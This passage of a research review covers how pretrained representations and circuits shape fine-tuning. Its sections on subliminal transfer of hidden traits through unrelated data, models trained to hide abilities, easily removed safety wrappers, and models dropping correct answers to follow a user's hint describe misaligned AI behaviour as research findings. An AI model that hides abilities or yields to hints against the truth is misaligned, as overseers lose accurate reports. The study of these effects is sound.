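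The effect held across several pairs of models. Distilling one good model into eight others raised seven of them to between 0.27 and 0.35, and the eighth to 0.20. The pretraining data for two of the eight contained no statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world. In 25 runs that later trained models with this kind of pretraining on the missing relations, none exceeded 0.205, but distillation raised one such model from 0.08 to 0.32.

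### The same test in language models

Researchers have pretrained the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, ten times each with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about 400 invented people, each living in one of 60 invented cities in 20 invented countries. The training text includes each person's city, each city's country, and, for 240 of the people, the country they live in. They then tested the models on the countries of the other 160 people, which requires combining two facts learned separately.

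Plain fine-tuning scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at the smaller model size and from 0.30 to 0.54 at the larger. For the weakest small model, the researchers compared distillation from a strong model with a control that kept the weak model close to its own earlier activations. At layer 10 of 12, distillation scored 0.403 and the control 0.256, compared with 0.222 for plain fine-tuning. Matching the strong model's outputs again made little difference, although the two models then agreed on 92 to 96 per cent of next tokens.

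At 410 million parameters, distillation at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one weak model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Every distilled run beat every control run in 22 of the 24 combinations of models, layers and settings. The researchers chose these layers after a first attempt failed to beat the control using layers 8 and 12 and a stronger distillation loss. They also report each run's best score during training. The comparison with the control is fair, but someone applying the method to a new model would have to search for settings that work.

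### What happens when the representation can barely move

In plain fine-tuning, a model without a usable map can still learn the training questions, because gradient descent changes the layers that represent the cities until the answers for these particular groupings are correct. A model with a good map needs less change, since it mainly has to learn to compute the angle from positions it already represents. Both models then score well on familiar questions, but only the model with the good map has a method that works for any four cities.

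The weight changes fit this account. Models that generalized better had changed less from their pretrained weights, with a correlation of −0.40. The difference was in the layers up to the fifth, where the city representations form. The last layer changed by similar amounts in models that generalized well and models that generalized poorly.

To discourage changes to the representation, Yang and Park then fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty for moving the layer-5 activations away from a recent snapshot of the same model. Accuracy on familiar questions, which had been near 0.89 for most models, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with cross-group accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with poor maps could no longer learn the task by rebuilding them, so they failed on the training questions too.

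This gives developers a test that needs no cross-group data. If a model learns the task under the penalty, its existing representation probably supports the task. A cut-off of 0.70 on familiar questions distinguished well between models that generalized and models that didn't, with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But developers have to fine-tune the model to get its score, so they can't use the score to forecast how fine-tuning will go.

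The penalty also needs tuning. Two good models generalized worse than under plain fine-tuning when they were tied strongly to their original activations instead of to a regularly updated snapshot. Some tasks require a model to change its representation, so a model that fails them under the penalty might still be able to learn them without it.

### No reliable way to pick the good models

Yang and Park also tried ten measurements on the untouched base models, and none reliably identified the good ones.

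Most of the measurements summarized the shape of the layer-5 representation, such as how many dimensions it used, how far apart the two groups of cities were, or how well a linear probe fitted on one group predicted the coordinates of the other. Their correlations with generalization were all between -0.16 and 0.16. The weak correlation for the probe is surprising, because it seems to measure what the cross-group test requires.

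The best measurement was how well a linear probe could read the correct angle from each frozen model's activations on questions from the new task. The probe was trained on the activation at the equals sign, where the model would have to begin its answer. This measurement is similar to extractability. The probe's score had a correlation with generalization of 0.32 after plain fine-tuning and 0.64 under the penalty.

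The 27 models with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 good ones, compared with the one or two expected by chance. A developer who picked one of these 27 would have got a good model only about a quarter of the time, and more than half of the good models were not among them. The sample is too small to show that the probe selects better than pretraining loss, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between their success rates runs from −0.04 to 0.41.

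Park's earlier experiments suggest one reason probes fall short. A probe shows what a model represents when it processes text, but gradient descent may change the model along other directions. Park pretrained a model on all seven tasks, and a linear probe could read a clean map of the world from it. Park then fine-tuned the model on statements about the 100 invented cities, one task at a time. Training on angles made the new cities usable in all seven tasks, but training on distances made them usable only for distances. Adding distance statements to another task gave worse results than training on that task alone, and the new cities ended up off the map that the probe had found.

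In that case, the new cities carried over less when the representations of a model trained only on distances were less similar to those of models trained only on other tasks. Park describes this relationship as correlational and the prediction as weak.

### Why identical outputs can hide a difference

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse networks simple enough to show mathematically how two models with the same outputs can learn different things from the same data. In a diagonal linear network, each input feature x_d has its own coefficient β_d, and the output is Σ β_d x_d. The network stores each coefficient as a product of a hidden weight and an output weight. (The full version subtracts a second product, so that coefficients can be negative.)

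A feature's coefficient is its hidden weight times its output weight, so a coefficient of 1 can be 1 × 1 or 10 × 0.1. The pretraining loss depends only on the product, so it is the same in both cases. Before fine-tuning, the researchers keep the hidden weights and reset the output weights, as developers often do when they give a model a new output layer. A feature with a hidden weight of 10 then has a large advantage over one with a hidden weight of 1, because the same change to the output weight has ten times the effect.

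Three settings control this. The overall size of the initial weights is c. Their relative size is λ, which runs from −1, where the output weights are larger, to 1, where the hidden weights are. The output weights start fine-tuning at γ. If many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty Σ q_k(β_d), where each feature has its own constant k_d:

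q_k(z) = (√k / 4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)],

√k_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ².

Here b_d is the feature's coefficient after pretraining. This penalty describes the solution that gradient descent reaches from these starting weights; it is not a term added to the loss. A larger k_d lowers the penalty for using a feature.

When c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has √k_d = 0.002 × 1,001 ≈ 2.002, and the penalty for a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is 0.23. A feature with a pretrained coefficient of 0 has √k_d = 0.002 × 2 = 0.004, and the penalty for the same fine-tuned coefficient is 2.95, nearly 13 times as large.

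Suppose the model fits the fine-tuning data whenever these two coefficients add up to 1. The slope of the penalty is ½ arcsinh(2z/√k), and the total penalty is smallest when both slopes are equal, so the coefficients are in the ratio of the two values of √k_d, about 500 to 1. The fine-tuned model relies almost entirely on the old feature, although the new one would fit the data equally well.

The table compares how hard it is to learn a coefficient of 1 under other settings, with γ = 0. All three networks compute the same function at the end of pretraining.

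| c | λ | Feature used in pretraining | Unused feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.23 | 2.95 | 12.7 |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 2.15 | 5.26 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Pretraining has left the last network with almost no preference for the old feature, so the network would learn less efficiently from fine-tuning data that require it.

Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes. They call fine-tuning "lazy" if it mostly reweights existing features and "rich" if it changes the features themselves. In the networks they studied, rich fine-tuning favours solutions that use few features. They compared the regimes on tasks that needed only new features, tasks that needed exactly the pretrained features, and tasks that needed only a small subset of the pretrained features.

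| Regime | Where it arises | Penalty | Best when the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Σ \|β_d\| | New features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | Σ β_d² / \|b_d\| | All pretrained features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large c or γ | Σ β_d² | None of the three |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate values | Between the first two | A few pretrained features |

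No setting combines the strongest preference for pretrained features with the strongest preference for using few features. In the worked example, doubling the coefficient of the pretrained feature raises its penalty by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.23 to 0.82, while doubling that of the unused feature raises its penalty by a factor of about 2.2, from 2.95 to 6.60. A steeply rising penalty encourages the network to use many features, so the lower penalty on pretrained features weakens the tendency to select only a few of them.

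The researchers also tested the theory on ResNets, a type of image classifier. They pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard dataset and fine-tuned on the other two, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. The individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order, and the researchers didn't control how many features the tasks shared.

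The theory does not explain Yang and Park's results. All 278 of their models started with weights of the same scale, so c and λ did not differ in the way the theory requires, and a map of the world is not a list of independent features. But the theory does show that a network's outputs, and therefore its loss, do not determine how it will respond to new data, so a forecast has to use some measurement of the weights or activations.

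### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

A high penalty makes an unused feature harder to learn, but not impossible. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) derives how much data a network needs to learn one missing feature. In the paper's setting, the correct output is a sum of m + 1 units, each of which responds to one direction in the input. The pretrained network has already learned m of these directions, and it has one more unit with very small weights pointing in a random direction.

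In two-timescale fine-tuning, the output weights learn much faster than the hidden ones. The proof covers the limit in which the output weights adjust instantly to whatever the hidden units currently represent. In that limit, a hidden unit's direction changes at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the size of its weights. Other things being equal, a unit with weights 100 times smaller turns 10,000 times faster. The spare unit can therefore turn to the missing direction while the pretrained units barely move.

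Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, this finds the missing direction from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input dimensions. The number does not grow with m, so adding a feature to a network that already has 50 takes no more data than adding one to a network that has 20. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles, that exactly one is missing, and that d is at least on the order of m². If d is smaller, the spare unit may start where training leads to a wrong solution.

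A small experiment used 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, without requiring right angles. Ordinary fine-tuning reached almost zero training loss but damaged the known features and did worse on new data. Training only the output weights preserved the features but could not learn the missing one. Two-timescale training and a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values each did much better than these two methods, but needed more passes over the data. As in the city experiments, methods that fit the training data equally well generalized differently, and those that generalized better disturbed the existing representation less.

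A forecaster therefore can't conclude that a behaviour will be hard to teach just because the base model lacks a feature. The difficulty also depends on how many features are missing and on the training method. The result covers a missing direction, which every example helps to locate, but not facts the base model lacks, which each need their own examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

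In subliminal learning, the base model affects what a dataset teaches in a way that isn't visible in the data's content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and has it continue sequences of random numbers. The researcher removes any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

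Cloud and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that the effect occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model but not when they started from independently initialized ones. Their explanation depends on the shared starting weights θ. Suppose training the teacher to prefer cats changes its weights by a small amount Δ. To a first approximation, its outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs depend on the weights near θ. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is a multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student's weights never move against the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. The argument doesn't guarantee this if the student starts from different weights.

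The effect is much stronger between copies of the same model, but newer work shows that it doesn't require a shared base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in controlled ways. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

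| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are far above chance. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number sequences, preferences passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. But those probabilities cover animal names even when the text doesn't mention any animals. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, students learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer from the smaller model to the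 larger.

Other results are less favourable to transfer between unrelated models. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports two teacher-student pairs in which the teacher did not descend from a compatible base model. The teachers were much better at coding than the students, but no coding ability passed to the student in either pair.

The effect can also be fragile when the teacher and student share a base. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving copy, with a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. With the standard Qwen prompt, the figure was about 1 per cent. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter, but Tang and colleagues did find one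 in a small Pythia model.

Yang and Park tried to improve a poor model by matching its outputs to a good model's, but this failed. They compare the failure to subliminal learning because in both cases the teacher's outputs did not transfer everything to a model with a different base. Newer results weaken this comparison. Outputs can transfer a preference for an animal between models with different seeds, but they did not transfer a map of 5,175 cities.

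How receptive a model is also changes during pretraining. Tang and colleagues trained students from 13 checkpoints of a Pythia model on numbers from teachers made from the same checkpoints. Some checkpoints made effective teachers but poor students. The strength of transfer was roughly the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the two checkpoints were. Across 13 such grids of teachers and students, this formula explained 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in held-out results. They estimated both factors from other fine-tuning runs, not from the checkpoints' internals.

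## Entity tracking and the strengthening of existing circuits

Yang and Park's experiments compared the activations of whole layers, so they couldn't show which components are responsible for a model's behavior. Circuit studies identify those components in the base model and again after fine-tuning, then compare the two sets. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this with Meta's 2023 base model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Two of the three had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet both had become better at keeping track of objects in boxes.

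### Objects in boxes

Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Llama-7B gets 66 per cent of these right, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the seven objects.

To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching, which tests one connection between components at a time. They run the model on a prompt and record the probability of the correct object, p_org. They then run it on a second prompt with different objects, labels and question, and save the activations. Finally, they run the first prompt again, but replace what one component passes to another with the saved activation from the second prompt. If the correct object now has probability p_patch, the connection's score is

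(p_patch − p_org) / p_org.

A fall from 0.60 to 0.15 gives a score of −0.75, so the answer depends heavily on that connection. A score near zero means the connection hardly matters.

The team started with connections from attention heads to the final output and kept the heads with the most negative scores. They then looked for the heads that feed into those, and repeated this until they had four groups. After they removed heads that contributed almost nothing, 72 remained, counting a head once for each group it belongs to. They left all the MLPs in place.

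| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | The label's first mention | Probably collect information about that part of the prompt |
| Position Detectors | 20 | The label in the question | Find the object's position in the list |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | The last token | Use the position to find the object and copy it |

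The model thus finds the apple mainly by its place in the list. To show this, the researchers copied the output of the Position Transmitters from a prompt with a question about the third box into a prompt with a question about the first. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt, which was neither the right answer nor an object from the other prompt. How the model encodes the position is less clear. Adding random words at the start of the prompt made little difference to this test, but adding a box did.

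### Where the improvement came from

The researchers tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing each remaining head's output with its average. They also found a new circuit of 175 heads in Goat-7B, one of the two arithmetic models. The table shows accuracy with all heads active and with only one circuit's heads active.

| Model | Fine-tuning | All heads | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
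|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank adapter | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. The original 72 heads reach 0.73 in Goat, compared with 0.66 in Llama, so better versions of the old heads account for about 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained. The rest requires heads outside the original circuit. This division is rough because heads depend on one another. Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of Llama's, but a quarter of Llama's heads are missing from the corresponding groups in Goat.

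Cross-model activation patching (CMAP) shows which step improved. It runs both models on the same prompt, saves the output of a group of heads in the fine-tuned model, and inserts it into the base model at the same place. This works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which they apparently do. Inserting the output of Goat's Value Fetchers raised Llama to Goat's full accuracy, and inserting that of its Position Transmitters produced a substantial part of the gain. FLoat gave similar results.

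CMAP does not show that the old heads alone produced the gain. The researchers inserted the output of 56 of Goat's Value Fetchers, and at most 27 of these belong to the same group in Llama. A Value Fetcher's output also depends on what it receives from the earlier groups, so an improvement anywhere in the circuit affects this last step.

The top right figure in the table is the most interesting one for prediction. With its weights unchanged and only Goat's 175 heads active, Llama scores 0.77, which closes about two thirds of the gap to Goat's accuracy. Much of the ability was therefore already in the base model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama's other heads push its output away from the right answer. But the equivalent circuit from FLoat raised Llama only to 0.69, and in both cases the researchers needed the fine-tuned model to know which heads to keep.

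### Choosing the right name

In the box study, the improvement was a side effect of training on arithmetic. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, instead trained GPT-2-small directly on the task whose circuit they examined, indirect object identification. In this task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that appears only once.

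Earlier research had mapped the circuit for this task. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, and S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from it. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Negative name movers lower that name's score, and backup name movers take over if someone disables the name mover heads.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-small on 6,360 such sentences for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. It averaged 3.55 before training, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

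| Epochs | Full model | Circuit found after training | Part due to new heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

New heads joined the circuit, but they had the same functions as the original ones. They accounted for about a fifth of the circuit's performance after three epochs and under 2 per cent after 100. Most of the increase in performance came from the original heads. One name mover, for example, attended much less to the repeated name than before. A backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the negative name movers grew stronger, although they make the right answer less likely.

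Chhabra and colleagues call this circuit amplification. They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which GPT-2-small has to give a war an end date later than its start date.

### Corrupted data and recovery

The team also trained GPT-2-small on sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, a random name replaced the right one, so Mark might give flowers to Stephanie. After three epochs, the right name still scored higher than names that did not appear in the sentence, but only slightly. The name movers could no longer copy, because the S-inhibition heads now suppressed both names.

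Another dataset used sentences in which Mark gave the flowers to Mark. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 within five epochs, so the model strongly favored the wrong name. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it. A third kind of corruption, which replaced the second "Mark" with an unrelated name, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

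In both cases where the circuit changed, most of the damage was in heads that already belonged to it. When the researchers retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned within a few epochs and became stronger than before the corruption. The bad training was therefore easy to reverse, but how much the old circuit helped is less clear, because the correct sentences also teach the task directly. Comparing these models with a similar one that never had the circuit would show whether what was left of the circuit made relearning faster.

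### Tasks the base model could not do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that both studies used tasks the base models could already do. GPT-2 chooses the right name about 98 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, so training could only make it more confident. If a task requires a new ability, the base model may have no adequate circuit to strengthen.

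They therefore fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem that it mostly got wrong. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18 to 79 per cent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16 to 92 per cent on number sequences, and from 19 to 91 per cent on least common multiples.

The nodes in their circuits are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them. They estimated how much each edge affects the output and kept the top 5 per cent. The resulting circuits reproduced most of the model's behaviour before and after training. The base model's circuit reproduces a computation that usually gives the wrong answer, so finding a circuit for a task does not show that the model can do the task.

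The nodes stayed largely the same during fine-tuning, but the edges changed at two to three times the rate. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by rewiring existing components. They found the same pattern in two larger models and when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

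This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. Prakash and Chhabra mainly compared which heads were in the circuit and what they did, and by that measure Wang's circuits were also fairly stable. Wang and colleagues' way of counting changes also makes nodes look more stable than edges. A node with many connections stays in the circuit as long as one of them does, whereas an edge drops out as soon as its score falls below the cut-off. But the gains on these tasks were far larger than on the box task, so the rewiring is probably real and important.

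The team also asked whether the circuit for a combined task resembles the circuits for its parts. The combined task was to solve problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which the base model got right less than 1 per cent of the time. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the combined task's circuit. The two shared 69 of their top 100 edges by importance and 470 of their top 1,000. The circuits for the two parts shared 51 of their top 100 and 357 of their top 1,000. The merged circuit is a fair approximation of the combined task's circuit, but much of the overlap may consist of edges that all arithmetic tasks use.

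Wang and colleagues also used the merged circuit to find the five layers whose edges had changed most, and gave those layers more trainable parameters. Accuracy reached 65.5 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent when they chose the layers using the combined task's own circuit and 62.3 per cent when they chose them at random. Knowing how training changed the circuits for two simple tasks therefore helped somewhat in deciding how to train a model on a harder one. For a single task, the method requires fine-tuning the model an extra time to find the layers.

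*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 15 datasets. The circuits changed substantially even on tasks where the model began with over 85 per cent accuracy, and attention changed more than MLPs. The paper's measure adds up the changes in every edge's effect, so it rises whether an edge grows stronger or another edge replaces it. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had already mastered than on others. A base model's circuit therefore best predicts the trained model's circuit on tasks that need the least training.

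### What a forecast would require

In all of these studies, the researchers compared circuits after training. To turn the idea into a held-out forecast, someone would have to find circuits in a base model for many tasks, including some it can't do, and predict before training how many examples each task will need to reach a given accuracy. Predictions based on the circuits would also have to be better than predictions based on the base model's accuracy alone.

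Nobody appears to have published such a test by December 2026. Several studies from that year come close in different ways.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, predict which components will matter after fine-tuning. They first make a tiny trial run on 1 per cent of the data, at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate, which changes the weights θ by Δθ. They then extrapolate. If E(a) is component a's current effect on the task and S is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights change, the predicted effect is

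E_final(a) ≈ E(a) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ,

where K is how many times further than the trial run the full training is assumed to go. Because K is unknown, they average over ten values.

They tested the predictions on Mistral-7B by fine-tuning only the top-ranked 20 per cent of neurons. Arithmetic accuracy was 44 per cent with randomly chosen neurons, 56 per cent with a ranking from the base model, 87 per cent with a ranking taken after the trial run, and 99 per cent with the extrapolated ranking. Full fine-tuning with the same settings reached only 16 per cent, so the settings may have exaggerated these differences. The base model's internals were somewhat informative, but a small amount of training added much more information. The method predicts where learning will happen, but not how much training it will take.

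*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much computation training takes. The method selects a circuit in a pretrained model before training on the task and updates only that circuit. On VTAB-1k, a set of image classification tasks, the most efficient alternative needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. This shows that selecting a circuit in advance can reduce the computation needed for training, but the study doesn't use the circuit to predict how much will be needed.

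### Why finding the circuit is not enough

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows a document in its prompt when the document contradicts what the model has memorized. They found a direction in the activations that influences this choice, then trained the model in nine ways. Their main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so the mechanism may not have come from pretraining.

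On one test, the model initially followed the document in 56 per cent of cases where it gave either of the two answers. DPO raised this to 65 per cent and SFT on conflicting documents raised it to 62 per cent, while five versions of GRPO, a form of RL, produced figures between 56 and 60 per cent. On questions like those in its training data, DPO raised the figure from 59 to 96 per cent, and about nine tenths of a similar gain came in the first fifth of training.

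The models the researchers checked still relied on at least seven of the starting model's eight most important heads. Subtracting the original direction removed most of the gain from DPO and nearly all of the gain from SFT. Every training method started with the same mechanism, but only some strengthened it much. Most GRPO versions did not directly reward following the document, but one did and still gained less than a percentage point. A forecast of how much training is needed therefore has to account for the training method as well as the circuit.

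The clearest case of an existing circuit making a behaviour easy to learn involves an unwanted behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that give up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user writes "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of these switches. Most base models already follow such hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answer correctly in the first place.

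The team fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. However, without hints it answered about half the questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the other version, so the short training did not reproduce every effect of the longer training. The researchers did not predict how many examples would be needed, and they did not test a comparison behaviour for which the base model lacked a circuit.

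They also used a variant of cross-model patching to study a later stage of training. Models followed hints that suggested an answer more after RL than after DPO. In two model families, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions, which moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way towards the other's sensitivity to hints. They had set pass or fail rules for these tests beforehand. One family failed the first comparison with random layers because some of the random sets included a layer containing an important head of the circuit. In a second round, swapping random sets without such layers had little effect.

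To be practical, a forecast must also take less time and compute than the training itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), extracting one circuit from Pythia-1.4B took 13.9 hours. Faster methods, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, estimate the importance of every edge from a few passes through the model. Even these have to be weighed against a short trial run, which Chen, Zhu and Wang found more informative than the base model alone.

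## Small datasets and shallow changes

In Gupta, Zhang and Jin's experiment, about 200 ordinary examples were enough to make a base model follow hints in chat format. For some behaviours learned from so few examples, but not for others, tests indicate that training made only a shallow change to what the model could already do.

### Two hundred parameters, a thousand examples

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. Ordinary fine-tuning can move each of a model's D weights independently. They instead trained a short list z of d numbers and used a fixed random map P to turn it into a change to all the weights:

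θ = θ₀ + P(z).

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, and z starts at zero. The researchers tried many values of d and took the smallest one that reached 90 per cent of the full fine-tuning score as their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5 per cent.

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but fine-tuning had to adjust only 207 numbers to reach the target on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. In a smaller RoBERTa model, the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. Pretraining therefore reduces how much fine-tuning has to specify. However, measuring the intrinsic dimension requires fine-tuning the model many times, so it can't serve as a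 forecast.

The figure of 207 counts trainable numbers, not examples, of which the task had about 3,700. It is also weak evidence of how deep the change goes, because the random map spreads those numbers over the whole network, which lets a low-dimensional change alter every layer.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead cut the data, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses chosen for varied questions and a uniform, helpful style. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, on 43 per cent of 300 new prompts. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45 to 76 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as much data did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the answers.

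From these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They had shown that a model can learn the assistant style from few examples, but they did not look inside the model or test how easily the change could be undone. Their results suggest that the change was not very robust. The training data included 13 refusals or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. They also report that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer.

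### An ability under a wrapper

To find out whether fine-tuning changes an ability or only hides it, researchers need a model whose abilities they know. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made such models by compiling small programs into the weights of a transformer with a tool called Tracr, and by training other small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar.

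In the main experiment, a model learns in pretraining to count how often a, b or c occurs in a string, with a token naming the letter to count. Fine-tuning then trains it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contains exactly one more b than a, so the model can answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with five a's and two b's, this shortcut gives 6 instead of 2.

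Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The fine-tuned model computes g(C(x)), where C is the old ability, counting the a's, and g adds one. Its outputs make it look as if it has stopped counting a's and learned to count b's, but internally it still counts a's.

The method a model learned depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining examples involved counting b's, the fine-tuned model tended to adopt the shortcut and quickly got worse at reporting the number of a's. When 10 or 30 per cent did, the model usually learned to count b's properly, as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. This resembles Lovering and colleagues' result, in that the model relied on the more accessible cue.

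A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the middle of the network, even though the model seemed to have lost the ability to count them. Removing 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on the old task, restored this ability and made the model worse at the new task. Pruning only removes components, so the ones that count a's must have survived.

Their last test was reverse fine-tuning, which meant training the model on the original task again. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had never specialized in counting a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The surviving ability therefore gave only a moderate head start in the case where the wrapper was clearest.

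The team repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories a classifier labelled as having a twist. These results are for the higher of two learning rates used in the first round of fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
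|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most informative. Before retraining, that model was indistinguishable from one that had never seen a twist, but 30 steps later it wrote almost twice as many. Filtering alone had not suppressed twists, so their quick return is less surprising. After 3,000 steps, the model pretrained without twists had caught up.

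Other elicitation studies have found something similar in larger language models. After researchers trained a model to hide an ability, a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore it. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could also accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose.

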